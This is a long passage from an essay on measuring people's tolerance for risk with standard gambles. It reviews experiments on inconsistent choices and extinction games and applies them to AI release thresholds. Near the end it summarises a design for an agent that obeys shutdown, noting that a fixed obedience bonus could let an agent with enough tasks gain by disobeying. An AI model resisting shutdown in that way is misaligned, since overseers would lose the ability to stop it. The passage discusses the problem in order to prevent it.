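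Leaving out costs was a reasonable way to isolate military value, but the utilities alone therefore can't show what the Army should have required. Building a more reliable vehicle usually costs more, which is a reason against requiring 0.999, but a less reliable vehicle needs more repairs and spare parts. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) warned that accepting slightly lower reliability to save money could produce a system that is substantially more expensive over its lifetime. The best requirement could therefore be higher than military needs alone would justify.

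### Asking where a number comes from

Singpurwalla's approach does show how to question a requirement without just proposing a different one. One general may want 0.999 because he believes a mission would fail if even a few vehicles broke down. A second may want to save on repairs, and a third may have copied the figure from an earlier programme. Gambles about military value would test the first reason, and an estimate of repair costs would test the second. If the new vehicle has a different job, the figure's use in the earlier programme is no reason to keep it.

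The National Research Council later recommended that the Pentagon justify its reliability requirements in much the same way. Arthur Fries, who had told Singpurwalla about the vehicle problem, chaired the panel that wrote the report, and Singpurwalla was one of the experts who presented to it, according to the council. The panel knew of requirements that had been technically infeasible and noted that officials sometimes set optimistic ones to win early support for a system. It recommended that the Pentagon show that each requirement is necessary either for a high probability of mission success or to limit lifetime costs, and that outside experts review the justification before the Pentagon invites bids.

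Without a justification of this kind, it is hard to tell how much is lost when someone relaxes a requirement. The Marine Corps and the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a senior Pentagon committee, lowered the amphibious vehicle's requirement from 70 hours between failures to 43.5, as DOT&E reported in 2005. By the formula above, this reduced the share of vehicles expected to complete a 24-hour mission from 71% to 58%. The prototypes still fell far short of the new requirement, averaging only 4.5 hours between breakdowns in tests the following year. In 2010, DOT&E still listed 43.5 hours as the requirement for full production, but the programme needed to demonstrate only 22 hours before a decision on early production, a level at which about a third of the vehicles would complete the mission. With utilities for those three shares, the Marine Corps could have calculated how much military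 value it was giving up at each step.

An interviewer could question an AI company's threshold in the same way. If an executive said the risk of a catastrophe must stay below one in a million, the interviewer could ask what benefits would justify a risk of one in 100,000, and whether the executive chose the figure for its consequences or because it sounded safe. The interviewer would need to ask the person who set the threshold. Singpurwalla interviewed a planner who already considered such requirements fanciful, so we can't learn from the study why the generals wanted 0.999 or how they would have answered.

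## Do people's answers to different gambles agree?

The military planner seemed risk-averse in his answers to one set of questions and risk-seeking in his answers to another. Larger experiments have often found the same kind of contradiction. If an executive's utility for delay depends on how the interviewer words the question, any release threshold based on that utility will too.

An analyst can run at least four checks. Suppose the executive's utility for a year's delay is 0.98.

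- *Repetition*: when the interviewer repeats a question, the executive should usually give the same answer.
- *Order*: if the executive prefers a three-month delay to a year's, its utility should be above 0.98.
- *Anchors*: the utility of a year's delay should still come out at 0.98 if the interviewer replaces the catastrophe with a milder harm and converts the answer to the original scale.
- *Format*: if the interviewer offers a 98% chance of the benefits and asks what length of delay would be equally good, the answer should be a year.

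Passing all four wouldn't prove that the executive would act on these answers. But a clear failure means that either some answers are wrong or expected utility theory doesn't describe this person.

### Asking the same question again

Chen and Liu give a range of 75% to 85% for how often people repeat their choices, citing Hey's *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?* (2001), an experiment in which people answered the same questions five times. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn's *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (2024) puts the figure for Hey's experiment higher, at 89.8% from one round to the next. The 2024 paper's own results do fall within Chen and Liu's range. In one experiment, 155 people chose between 47 pairs of gambles four times and picked the same option 80.7% of the time. In another, 28 people faced 72 pairs twelve times within a week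 and did so 76.0% of the time.

A group's choices between gambles are more stable than those of its individual members. In *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023), people answered 91 questions twice and changed slightly more than 29% of their choices, but the more popular option changed in only four questions. This stability is reassuring for a survey of the public, but not for an analyst who has only two executives to interview.

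Practice makes people more consistent, but sometimes this is because they adopt a simple rule. In Spicer and colleagues' first experiment, 88% of people moved away from the gambles with higher average payoffs as the rounds went on. They increasingly picked whichever gamble had the smaller chance of the worst outcome. An executive who adopted that rule would choose delay at any risk above zero, so their answers would be perfectly consistent and the analyst would report a risk tolerance of zero.

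Other results are more encouraging. Dohmen and Gerasimou (*Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, 2025) showed 308 people the same 15 menus of gambles five times. More people's choices fit expected utility theory in the last round than in the first. Hey found that the noise in choices faded for some people and stayed high for others.

Consistency in an interview may also not carry over to other decisions. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) compared 1,055 people's choices between gambles to their supermarket purchases. Those who chose consistently between gambles did not necessarily choose consistently at the supermarket.

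### Changing the anchors

Most people pass the check on order. In three of the pairs in Spicer and colleagues' first experiment, one gamble was clearly better than the other, and 155 of 166 people chose the better one at least ten times out of twelve. People can fail the check because they aren't paying attention or because each utility is estimated from too few questions, as with the planner's utilities of 0.93 and 0.92.

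The check on anchors is harder to pass. Suppose the executive has already given a wave of cyberattacks on hospitals a utility of 0.9. The interviewer now offers a choice between a year's delay and a gamble that leads to either the benefits or the cyberattacks. If the executive is indifferent when the chance of the benefits is 80%, the utility of delay is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98

which matches the direct answer. If they insist on a 90% chance, the utility is 0.99, and the limit on the risk of catastrophe falls from 2% to 1%. Analysts call a series of linked questions like this *chained gambles*.

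In practice, chaining tends to raise utilities. *The Endowment Effect and Expected Utility* (Morrison, 1998) analysed a British survey of 414 people about road injuries. When the bad outcome of the gamble was death, one permanent injury had a mean utility of 84.6 out of 100. When the bad outcome was a worse injury, whose own utility came from a gamble with death, the first injury's mean utility was 93.9. The lower figure implies that people would accept a 15% risk of death to avoid the injury, and the higher one implies only 6%. The longer chain gave a higher utility in all eight of Morrison's comparisons of this kind.

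### Naming a probability or naming an amount

*Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, by John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker (1985), applied the fourth check by using each person's first answer to build a second question. Suppose someone says that a 50% chance of $200 is worth a sure $80 to them. The interviewer later asks what chance of $200 would be as good as a sure $80. They should say 50%. If they say 60%, $80 has a utility of 0.5 in one format and 0.6 in the other.

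Four groups each answered four pairs of questions. People were more risk-averse when they named a probability than when they named an amount, and Morrison reports that the difference was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 cases.

A person who treated every 50% chance as 40% would still pass this test, because the distortion would be the same in both questions, so that kind of error can't explain the failures. Hershey and Schoemaker also showed that random errors can bias utilities, but wouldn't produce the pattern they found. They concluded that people who are offered a sure $80 start to treat it as their own, so getting nothing feels like losing $80 and they demand better odds. Morrison proposes a similar explanation, the *endowment effect*, the tendency to value something more once one owns it. Hershey and Schoemaker had thought that effect didn't fit their data, but both explanations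 depend on what the person regards as their starting point.

The starting point from which an executive judges gains and losses could easily vary. An executive who thinks of the model as still in the laboratory may see a catastrophe as a terrible loss and the benefits as a bonus. After promising customers a launch date, the same executive may see delay as a loss too, and accept more risk to avoid it. The interviewer's opening number can also affect the answers. Johnson and Schkade's *Bias in Utility Assessments* (1989) found that giving people an explicit number to start from could change both the size and direction of the bias.

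Some apparent contradictions may be noise. Suppose a person slightly prefers a sure amount to a gamble. They might pick the sure amount 90% of the time in a simple choice, but value it more highly than the gamble only 55% of the time, because putting a value on something is harder than choosing. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* looked at 747 earlier experiments. In roughly 70% to 80% of them, people picked the safer option more often than their stated values implied, but stable preferences plus noise could account for the results in 80% to 90% of the experiments.

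For some of these experiments, however, the researchers could run a stricter test by comparing each person's choices with the same person's stated values. They divided the results into 84 groups and rejected the hypothesis of stable preferences in about 80% of them, assuming that preferences and noise both follow normal distributions. Choices tended to be more cautious than stated values when people compared a sure amount with a gamble that had two outcomes, as in the executive's question, but less cautious when the gamble had three. An analyst therefore can't correct the inconsistency by adjusting every utility in the same direction.

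### The Allais problem

Maurice Allais argued in 1953 that sensible people break the independence axiom. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested a version of his choice problem in *Prospect Theory* (1979). Of 95 people, 80% preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. But 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning 4,000 has a utility of 1. Preferring the certain 3,000 in the first choice means that the utility of 3,000 is above 0.8, but preferring the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second means that it is below 0.8, so no utilities fit both answers.

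The executive may therefore find a delay more attractive when it is guaranteed than when it is part of a gamble. Suppose they choose a year's delay over a release with a 3% risk of catastrophe. If they then learn there is a 75% chance that a regulator will ban the model whatever they do, they might switch to release, which breaks the axiom. Their real options are never certain, so an interview that offers a guaranteed delay could underestimate the risk they would accept at work.

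Not everyone behaves this way. Andreoni and Sprenger (2011) found in *Uncertainty Equivalents* that expected utility theory performs well when no option is close to certain, but fails near certainty for about 40% of people. *Ranking Versus Choice in the Elicitation of Preferences* compared rankings of gambles with choices between pairs, and concluded that choosing between pairs may produce much of this version of the effect. Other violations of expected utility theory persisted in the rankings.

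One remedy is to remove the certain option, as McCord and de Neufville proposed in *Lottery Equivalents* (1986). The executive would compare two gambles. The first gives a 50% chance of a year's delay, the second gives a chance *r* of the benefits, and both otherwise end in the catastrophe. If the executive is indifferent when *r* is 49%, the utility of delay is 0.49/0.5, or 0.98. But both gambles have about a 50% chance of killing a million people, so the choice is hard to take seriously as a business decision. The answer also has to be very precise, because an *r* of 49.5% would raise the utility to 0.99 and halve the release limit.

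### Correcting for probability weighting and loss aversion

Kahneman and Tversky explained many of these patterns with two ideas. *Probability weighting* means that people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large probabilities were smaller. *Loss aversion* means that a loss affects people more than a gain of the same size. In 1992, they estimated that the typical person gives losses 2.25 times as much weight as gains.

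Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed using such estimates to correct utilities. When the sure option is the person's starting point, the gain from the best outcome is 1 − *u* and the loss from the worst is *u*, where *u* is the sure option's true utility. At the indifference probability *p*, the weighted gain and loss balance:

*w*⁺(*p*) × (1 − *u*) = 2.25 × *w*⁻(1 − *p*) × *u*

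Here *w*⁺ and *w*⁻ are the weights people give to the probabilities of gains and losses. Solving for *u* gives the corrected utility,

*u* = *w*⁺(*p*) / (*w*⁺(*p*) + 2.25 × *w*⁻(1 − *p*))

The table applies this to the executive, using Tversky and Kahneman's estimates of the weights.

| Stated risk tolerance | Weight on the benefits | Weight on the catastrophe | Corrected risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
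| 10% | 0.71 | 0.17 | 35% |
| 2% | 0.87 | 0.062 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.008 | 1.9% |

If an executive said they would accept a 2% risk of catastrophe, the correction would raise that figure to 14%. Releasing a model on that basis would be hard to defend. The correction assumes that extra weight on losses is a mistake, but the executive may believe that avoiding harm matters more than providing benefits.

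The correction makes the formats agree better. In the 2001 experiment, it removed the gap between naming a probability and naming an amount. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) tested five methods on 65 economics students in Murcia, with at least a week between sessions. Prospect theory fitted the answers best of the theories compared, but it improved on expected utility theory only when one option was certain. When both options were gambles, neither theory failed. Two formats can still agree on a number that is wrong. The seizure study's utility of 0.504 for one mild seizure a year already seemed too low, and the correction would lower it to about 0.29.

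Researchers also disagree about the theory behind the correction. Andreoni and Sprenger found strong evidence against prospect theory's probability weighting and considered a direct preference for certainty the simplest explanation. Harrison and Swarthout argue that prospect theory needs to do "a much better job of explaining the data". In *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023) dispute some researchers' claim that loss aversion disappears when the stakes are small. An analyst should therefore report the uncorrected utility and show any correction beside it.

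### Are people responding to risk or to complexity?

People may also make these errors because gambles are hard to evaluate. The economist Ryan Oprea tested this in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024) by asking people to value sets of 100 boxes containing money. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box chosen at random. In the "mirror" version, they would receive the average of all the boxes, so there was no risk. If ten boxes each contained $25 and the rest were empty, the mirror was worth exactly $2.50.

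People misjudged the mirrors in much the same way as the lotteries. They valued mirrors too highly when few boxes contained money and too little when most did, which looks like probability weighting. People who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to show stronger patterns of this kind with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what economists had interpreted as attitudes to risk is a response to complexity.

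Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu replied in a 2025 comment that many participants had not understood the task. Those who answered every comprehension question correctly on the first attempt mostly valued the mirrors close to their true worth, but still showed the usual patterns with lotteries. This is good evidence that risk has an effect of its own. Complexity may still matter, because people who make no mistakes on such questions may also be better at the arithmetic.

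*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) also linked inconsistency to difficulty. People choosing between payments at different dates contradicted themselves in about 5% of the easiest comparisons and about 20% of the hardest. The study counted a comparison as harder when the options differed in many ways but were close in overall value. A year's delay and a small chance of a million deaths have almost nothing in common, so the executive's question is likely to be very hard when the two options seem about equally bad. If difficulty causes much of the error, clearer questions would help more than a correction formula.

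### Do other measures of risk-taking agree?

Two studies from 2017 compared many measures of risk-taking in the same 1,507 adults. One of them, *The risk elicitation puzzle* by Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, used six risk-taking tasks, such as choosing between gambles. People who seemed cautious in one task were often not especially cautious in another. They also used different strategies in different tasks, and fitting prospect theory to their choices did not make the results consistent.

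In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues compared 39 measures, including questionnaires, tasks and reports of real behaviour such as smoking. People's stated willingness to take risks was only weakly related to what they did in the tasks. The questionnaire answers agreed with one another and changed little over six months, while the task results were less stable.

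These results are a reason not to measure an executive's "risk attitude" with small bets and apply it to catastrophes. But the tasks involved different outcomes and probabilities, so some disagreement between answers is compatible with expected utility theory. A person can reasonably take more risk with £10 than with their health. A better test of the standard gamble would compare people's answers to several questions about the same outcomes.

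### A survey that tested its own model

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, included such a test in a survey of 300 people in Britain. They described five lives, from one with a wonderful job and a close family to one of illness, poverty and loneliness, and added death as the worst outcome. Participants chose between a middling life for certain and a gamble between the next better and next worse outcomes. The chance of the worse outcome started at one in two and fell in steps, to as low as one in a million, until the participant accepted the gamble.

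Four such gambles are just enough to work out every utility. Any four answers would fit perfectly, so they can't show whether a person's answers contradict each other. The researchers therefore asked four more questions about other combinations of lives, then fitted a logit model to each person's eight answers.

The model met the usual standard for a good fit, a "pseudo-R²" above 0.2, for only 53% of participants, even though that standard is fairly lenient. If the comparison is with a coin flip, a value of 0.2 means that the model typically gave the option a person chose a probability of about 57% instead of 50%. The model also had five adjustable numbers for each person, which would improve the fit even if some answers were random.

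The same participants were more cautious when choosing for others as policymakers. They chose between the same life for everyone and a policy that would make some people better off and others worse off. They knew the policy would affect them too, but not how. When choosing for themselves, the median participant refused a one-in-two chance of a worse outcome but accepted one in five. As a policymaker, the median participant refused to make one person in five worse off but accepted one in ten. If the people harmed would die, the median participant refused one in ten but accepted one in a hundred.

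73% of participants were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives. People who took more risks for themselves also tended to accept more inequality (correlation 0.62), and neither attitude was related to their politics. An interviewer therefore has to say who would be harmed. The executive's question doesn't exactly match either version, because a release would kill either a million people at once or no one, whereas the policy would definitely harm a fixed share of the population.

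### Showing people their contradictions

Defenders of expected utility theory reply that people make mistakes about gambles, as they do in arithmetic, and would correct them if they noticed. Leonard Savage, who helped develop the theory, gave inconsistent answers when he first saw Allais's problem. After thinking it over, he decided he had made an error and changed one of his answers.

Ordinary participants have not always followed his example. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had students answer Allais's problem and then read written arguments for and against the independence axiom. Few students changed their minds, and most of those who had violated the axiom continued to do so.

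In later experiments, people were more willing to revise their choices. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments. They showed the students which of their choices conflicted, broke each conflict into simple steps and let them reconsider. The revised choices were more consistent with every axiom except one related to regret. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow. When a later choice broke a rule they had endorsed, many people changed the choice to fit it.

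Participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment could also have kept the choice and dropped the rule, so it is harder to dismiss the changes as politeness towards the experimenter. The contrast with Slovic and Tversky's results suggests that taking people through a contradiction in small steps convinces them more than giving them a general argument to read. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommended their correction for when interactive sessions are not possible, so an executive who can spare an hour should have the chance to revise their own answers.

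It is less clear what a revised answer represents. The executive may have had a stable preference all along and needed help to express it, or they may have constructed the preference during the interview. Pedroni and colleagues favour the second interpretation of their own results.

To test whether reconciling conflicting answers reveals a preference people already had, an analyst could vary which answer they see first. Suppose several executives each give delay a utility of 0.98 in the direct question and 0.99 in the chained one. The interviewer could show half of them the direct answer first and the other half the chained answer first, then ask each to settle on one number. If the two groups settled on similar numbers and repeated them a month later, that would suggest they already had this preference. If each group mostly kept the number it saw first, the order of the answers would have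 determined the result.

An answer constructed during an interview can still be useful, since people often work out what they value by thinking through hard cases. But the interviewer is then partly responsible for the threshold. If one interviewer leads an executive to a limit of 2% and another leads the same executive to 1%, the company can't choose between them by asking which limit the executive held beforehand.

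## Can the method measure tolerance for very unlikely catastrophes?

The examples so far have mostly used risk tolerances of around 2%. A more cautious executive might accept only a one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe, or none at all, and some estimates of the risk from AI are also that low. Growiec and Prettner report a forecast from the website Metaculus of about a 3% chance that AI wipes out all or nearly all of humanity by 2100, but they also describe a scenario, which they associate with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, in which the risk is below 0.01%. To compare an executive's tolerance with such estimates, an interviewer has to be able to distinguish a tolerance of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000.

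### How many answers would it take?

Suppose the executive's true tolerance is 0.1%, and the interviewer would be content with a standard error of half that, or 0.0005. Suppose also that the executive's choices follow the logit model with a noise parameter *σ* of 0.02, whatever risk the question mentions. If the interviewer could ask all *n* questions near the point of indifference, the share of "release" answers would have a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. Near that point, the chance of choosing release changes by 1/(4*σ*) for each unit of risk, so the standard error of the tolerance is

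2 × *σ*/√*n* = 0.04/√*n*

This falls to 0.0005 when *n* is 6,400. The interview would last almost 27 hours at four questions a minute. If the true tolerance were one in a million, the same relative accuracy would take 6.4 billion answers.

The result is very different if the noise depends on ratios between risks. Statisticians measure these with *log-odds*, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). For small risks, going from 0.1% to 0.2% is the same step in log-odds as going from 1% to 2%. If *σ* is 1 on this scale, 100 answers give a standard error of 2/√100, or 0.2, which is roughly 20% of the tolerance, whether the tolerance is 0.1% or one in a million.

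An interviewer can't choose between these assumptions by asking about ordinary risks. Both imply nearly the same amount of noise for an executive with a tolerance of 2%, who would accept a 1% risk 62% of the time under the first and 67% under the second. Telling them apart would take hundreds of answers. The predictions differ sharply only when the tolerance is tiny. The table shows how often an executive with a tolerance of 0.1% would accept each of three risks.

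| Risk in the question | Constant noise in probability | Constant noise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 51% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 39% | 9% |

Asking this executive 20 questions about a 1% risk would be a fair test of the two assumptions. Eighteen refusals would favour the second assumption, and 12 would favour the first. Until someone asks such questions, any claim about whether the method can reach risks of one in 1,000 depends mostly on a guess about the noise, which nobody has measured.

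Both calculations also leave out bias, which collecting more answers doesn't remove. Chanel and Chichilnisky (2011), in *Valuing life*, describe a common problem in surveys that ask people to price small changes in their risk of death. People don't lower their prices enough when the change is smaller, so their answers imply a higher value of life. An executive who treats one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 as the same "tiny" risk would give consistent answers, but they would be poor measures of the executive's tolerance for either risk.

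### Reaching small risks in steps

Chained gambles avoid tiny probabilities altogether. The interviewer could ask the executive three questions, each with the benefits of release as the good outcome:

1. What chance of 10,000 deaths makes the gamble exactly as good as a year's delay?
2. What chance of 100,000 deaths makes it exactly as good as 10,000 deaths for certain?
3. What chance of a million deaths makes it exactly as good as 100,000 deaths for certain?

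If the executive answers 10% each time, a year's delay is as good as a gamble with a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 chance of a million deaths. The risk tolerance is therefore 0.001, although no question involved a risk below 10%.

Health researchers chain gambles for a similar reason. Robinson and colleagues wanted a utility for a seizure on a single day, but thought people would find it too difficult to weigh one bad day against immediate death reliably. They replaced death with a poor state of health that had a utility of 0.1, then converted the answers to the full scale.

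If noise is constant in probability, the chain needs far fewer answers than direct questions do. With *σ* at 0.02 and 100 answers for each of its three links, the chain would estimate the executive's tolerance to within about 7%. Direct questions would need about 330,000 answers to do as well. But if noise is constant in log-odds, the chain is less accurate, because it combines the errors from three links. Its 300 answers would leave an error of about 31%, compared with 12% for 300 direct answers.

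Random errors in the links partly cancel, but errors in the same direction multiply. Suppose the executive's true answer at each of three links is 10%, so the chain should give 0.1%. If they say 20% each time, it gives 0.8%, which is eight times too high. If they say 5% each time, it gives 0.0125%, which is eight times too low.

Errors in the same direction are quite likely. In the British survey of road injuries described earlier, the risk of death that people would apparently accept fell from 15% to 6% when a link was added. Two extra links with the same effect would lower the executive's tolerance about sixfold. Insensitivity to large numbers would raise it. As Slovic explains in *Valuing life*, people value a life highly when it is the only one at risk, but much less when it is one of many. An executive who feels that 100,000 deaths are half as bad as a million would answer 50% to the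 third question. If they also answered 50% to the second, the chain would give a tolerance of 2.5% instead of 0.1%. The higher figure may reflect the executive's real preference or a failure to imagine the numbers.

The executive is also unlikely to notice if the product is wrong. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested how well people handle probabilities that must be multiplied. In their first experiment, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among three projects, each reducing a different threat to humanity. Humanity had to escape all three threats to survive, so the best plan maximised the product of the three survival chances. Suppose the chances of surviving two threats are 4% and 40%. Raising the first to 9% is better than raising the second to 80%, because 9% of 40% is 3.6%, while 4% of 80% is 3.2%.

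Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive. Descriptions that emphasised survival didn't fix this. An interviewer should therefore do the multiplication, show the executive the result and also ask the direct question. If the chain gives 0.1% and that risk horrifies the executive, they can go back and find the link they disagree with.

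### Making small probabilities easier to judge

*Frequency formats* replace percentages with counts, and work best when every count has the same base. For example, 5 in 100,000 is easier to compare with 10 in 100,000 than with 1 in 10,000, although the last two are equal. A *risk ladder* places an unfamiliar risk among familiar ones, usually with each rung ten times as likely as the one below. Coin flips can serve as a ladder, since the chance of ten heads in a row is about one in 1,000, twenty is about one in a million, and thirty is about one in a billion.

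These aids can help an executive understand the question, but they can also influence the answer. If one rung shows a nuclear regulator's limit, the executive may simply choose that rung. A ladder with tenfold steps also encourages people to think in ratios, so it could produce the log-odds pattern that makes small risks measurable. An interviewer could check this by repeating some questions with a different ladder, or without one.

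Letting the executive watch simulated releases instead might make matters worse. *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* (Maier, Harris and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that people who learn about a rare event by experience tend to choose as if it were less likely than it is. Experience often outweighs a written probability even when people have both. At a risk of one in 1,000, an executive who watched 100 simulated releases would have about a 90% chance of seeing no catastrophe. Extinction is an extreme case because no living person has experienced it.

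### Games that end in extinction

Maier and colleagues designed a game in which 157 people each made 100 choices between a safe gamble and a risky one. The safe gamble gave an even chance of a penny or nothing. The risky one gave a 47.5% chance of ten pence, a 47.5% chance of nothing and a 5% chance of "extinction", after which the player could earn no more. Players who went extinct kept their earlier winnings in the version called Keep and lost them in the version called Lose.

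A risky choice earns 4.25 pence more than a safe one on average, so it is worth a 5% chance of extinction only while the player has less than about 85 pence to lose. In the Keep version, a player can lose only future winnings, which shrink as the game goes on, so the best strategy is to play safe for the first 56 choices and then take the risk every time. In the Lose version, past winnings are at stake too, so the best strategy is to take risks early and become careful after a few wins.

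Players roughly followed both patterns. Halfway through, they took the risky gamble an estimated 47% of the time in the Keep version and 10% in the Lose version. They were too cautious in the Keep version, where 23% survived to the end, compared with 10% under the best strategy. In the Lose version 57% survived, which was not significantly different from the 67% under the best strategy.

Players made other mistakes in later experiments. *Decision making under extinction risk* reports three experiments with versions of the game in which players chose sensible general strategies but chased their losses, neglected potential future earnings and responded too little to the amount at stake. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, the chance of extinction was 2.5%, 5% or 10%, and players could pay to halve it. The same payment removes four times as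 much risk at 10% as at 2.5%, but players paid too much to reduce the small risks and too little to reduce the larger ones. An analyst who inferred the badness of extinction from the 10% rounds would therefore find it milder than one who used the 2.5% rounds. Measuring an executive's tolerance at convenient probabilities and extrapolating to tiny ones could mislead in the same way.

A background risk can also affect people's choices. Maier and colleagues describe an experiment by Amy Perfors and Nicholas Van Dam in which a rare event wiped out a player's winnings but let them keep playing. When only the riskier gamble could lead to this event, people avoided that gamble even when it was the better choice. When both gambles could lead to it, people preferred the riskier one even when it was worse. Executives who believe that a rival may cause a catastrophe anyway could likewise accept more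 extra risk than their own utilities justify.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people competed in pairs, choosing repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money, but raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% had no detectable effect on how often people chose unsafe development. They were more likely to choose it after their rival had done so. Their answers to a separate gamble question did not predict their choices.

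None of these losses resembles a catastrophe. In the extinction game, a player typically had about a pound at stake, still received $1.50 for taking part, and lost nothing outside the game. The games can test whether people understand that extinction removes future opportunities, but not how bad people think it would be. The smallest risk in the games, 2.5%, is also 25 times the executive's tolerance of one in 1,000.

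### People who accept no risk

Some people refuse a gamble however small the risk is. In 1998, Chanel and Chichilnisky surveyed the members of a French economics research centre by email. They asked whether members would take one of a billion identical pills for €152,450, tax-free, if one of the pills was deadly. Of the 64 who replied, 33 said no. Chanel repeated the question in 2009, and 77 of 120 people refused.

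By expected utility theory, each refusal implies that the person valued their own life at more than €152 trillion, about seven times the world's yearly output in 1998. Most surveys and wage studies give values of a few million dollars. The respondents should have understood the odds, since 84% of the first group had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics. Distrust of the odds doesn't explain much either, because someone who valued their life at €5 million would have reason to refuse only if they thought the pill had more than about a 3% chance of killing them.

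However, the answers were hypothetical, and 15 of the 57 people who answered both times changed their minds, 12 of them to refusing. Nine of the 15 had had children in between. One person who switched to accepting said they took "much bigger risks in everyday life" for less reward. Three others said the amount wasn't big enough, which suggests that they might have accepted a larger one.

An executive who chooses delay at every risk in the interview may have zero tolerance, or a tolerance smaller than the smallest risk offered. No finite list of questions can rule out the second possibility, but the interviewer can find out whether the refusal depends on the benefits. If the executive would accept a one-in-a-billion risk for a cure for cancer but not for a year's revenue, they have some tolerance, and the original benefits were too small to reveal it.

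Researchers sometimes exclude people who refuse to trade. *Using Time Trade-Off Methods to Elicit Short-Term Utilities Associated with Treatments*, a health study with 40 participants, excluded one who would not trade a poor state of health against death. Excluding one person in 40 may not change an average much, but at a company where two people decide, excluding the one who refuses would leave only the less cautious person's answers.

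### Is it irrational to refuse?

An executive who refuses a gamble however unlikely the catastrophe violates the continuity axiom, so ordinary utilities can't represent their preferences. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who defended the axiom, gave the example that most people prefer five cents to two cents, and two cents to death. By continuity, they should prefer five cents with a small enough risk of death to a certain two cents. Arrow admitted that this might sound "outrageous at first blush". Chanel and Chichilnisky calculate that someone who values their life at $5.5 million should accept a risk of about one in 180 million for the extra three cents.

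The usual defence, that people cross roads for small gains, shows only that many people accept tiny risks of death. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, point out that someone who refuses such risks may still be reasonable. They consider a better objection to refusing: a person who always refuses tiny risks for small gains could give up a very large total gain to avoid a total risk that is still tiny. They reply that a single refusal can be reasonable even if a policy of refusing would not be. An AI company releases models every few months and therefore needs a policy, so this reply helps it less.

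They also prove a result about chained gambles. Suppose there are five outcomes in descending order, from *a* (excellent) to *e* (disastrous). A person finds *b* exactly as good as some gamble between *a* and *c*, *c* as good as some gamble between *b* and *d*, and *d* as good as some gamble between *c* and *e*. If we replace *d* in the second gamble with the gamble between *c* and *e*, and then replace *c* in the first gamble with the result, the person must find *b* as good as a series of gambles that can end in *e*. The chance of ending in *e* is the product of the chances of the worse outcome at each step, which is above zero.

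An executive who trades off each pair of neighbouring harms is therefore committed to accepting some risk of the worst one. An interviewer who used only the chain would report a tolerance of 0.1% even for someone who would refuse the direct gamble at any odds. To avoid this conclusion, the executive must reject a step in the proof. They could deny that equally good options are interchangeable inside a gamble, as many people do in Allais's problem. They could refuse one of the trades between neighbouring outcomes, even though the loss is small. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suspect that the proof goes wrong by assuming that a chance of a small gain can always make up for the risk of a small loss. Or the executive could say that one link in the chain is not a small step, because the harm beyond it is of a different kind.

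It is hard to find such a break in the number of deaths. It would be odd to trade freely between 99,999 deaths and lesser harms but accept no risk of 100,000. Extinction is a better candidate, because even after several billion deaths there would be survivors who could rebuild. Extinction would also take everyone's life and prevent all future generations, whereas a person who crosses a road risks mainly their own life. On this view, people's willingness to cross roads is weak evidence of how they would treat a risk of extinction.

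But a difference in kind may justify a very small tolerance rather than zero. Societies also accept some risk of extinction itself, because they could spend far more on watching for asteroids but spend the money on ordinary goods instead. Someone who thinks no ordinary benefit can justify any extra risk of extinction has to condemn that choice too.

### Benefits that never outweigh the risk

*Lexicographic* utilities can represent a refusal to trade. They are a list of utilities that a person compares in order, the way words are alphabetized letter by letter. The executive would first compare the options' chances of avoiding extinction and consider the benefits only to break a tie. Such preferences are *non-Archimedean*, meaning that no number of gains in a lower-ranked utility can add up to a gain in a higher-ranked one.

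*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses this idea to design an AI agent that obeys a command to shut down. If obedience added a fixed bonus to the agent's utility, an agent with enough unfinished tasks could still gain more by disobeying. An infinite bonus would prevent that, but every obedient plan would then have infinite utility, so the agent couldn't rank one above another. A lexicographic list solves both problems by ranking obedience first and the tasks second.

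The method works less well when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues observe that an agent with "do not kill" at the top of its list might refuse to drive, since any journey could kill someone. They consider a shutdown command more suitable for that position because its meaning and consequences are clearer. Releasing a new AI model is more like driving, because its consequences are uncertain.

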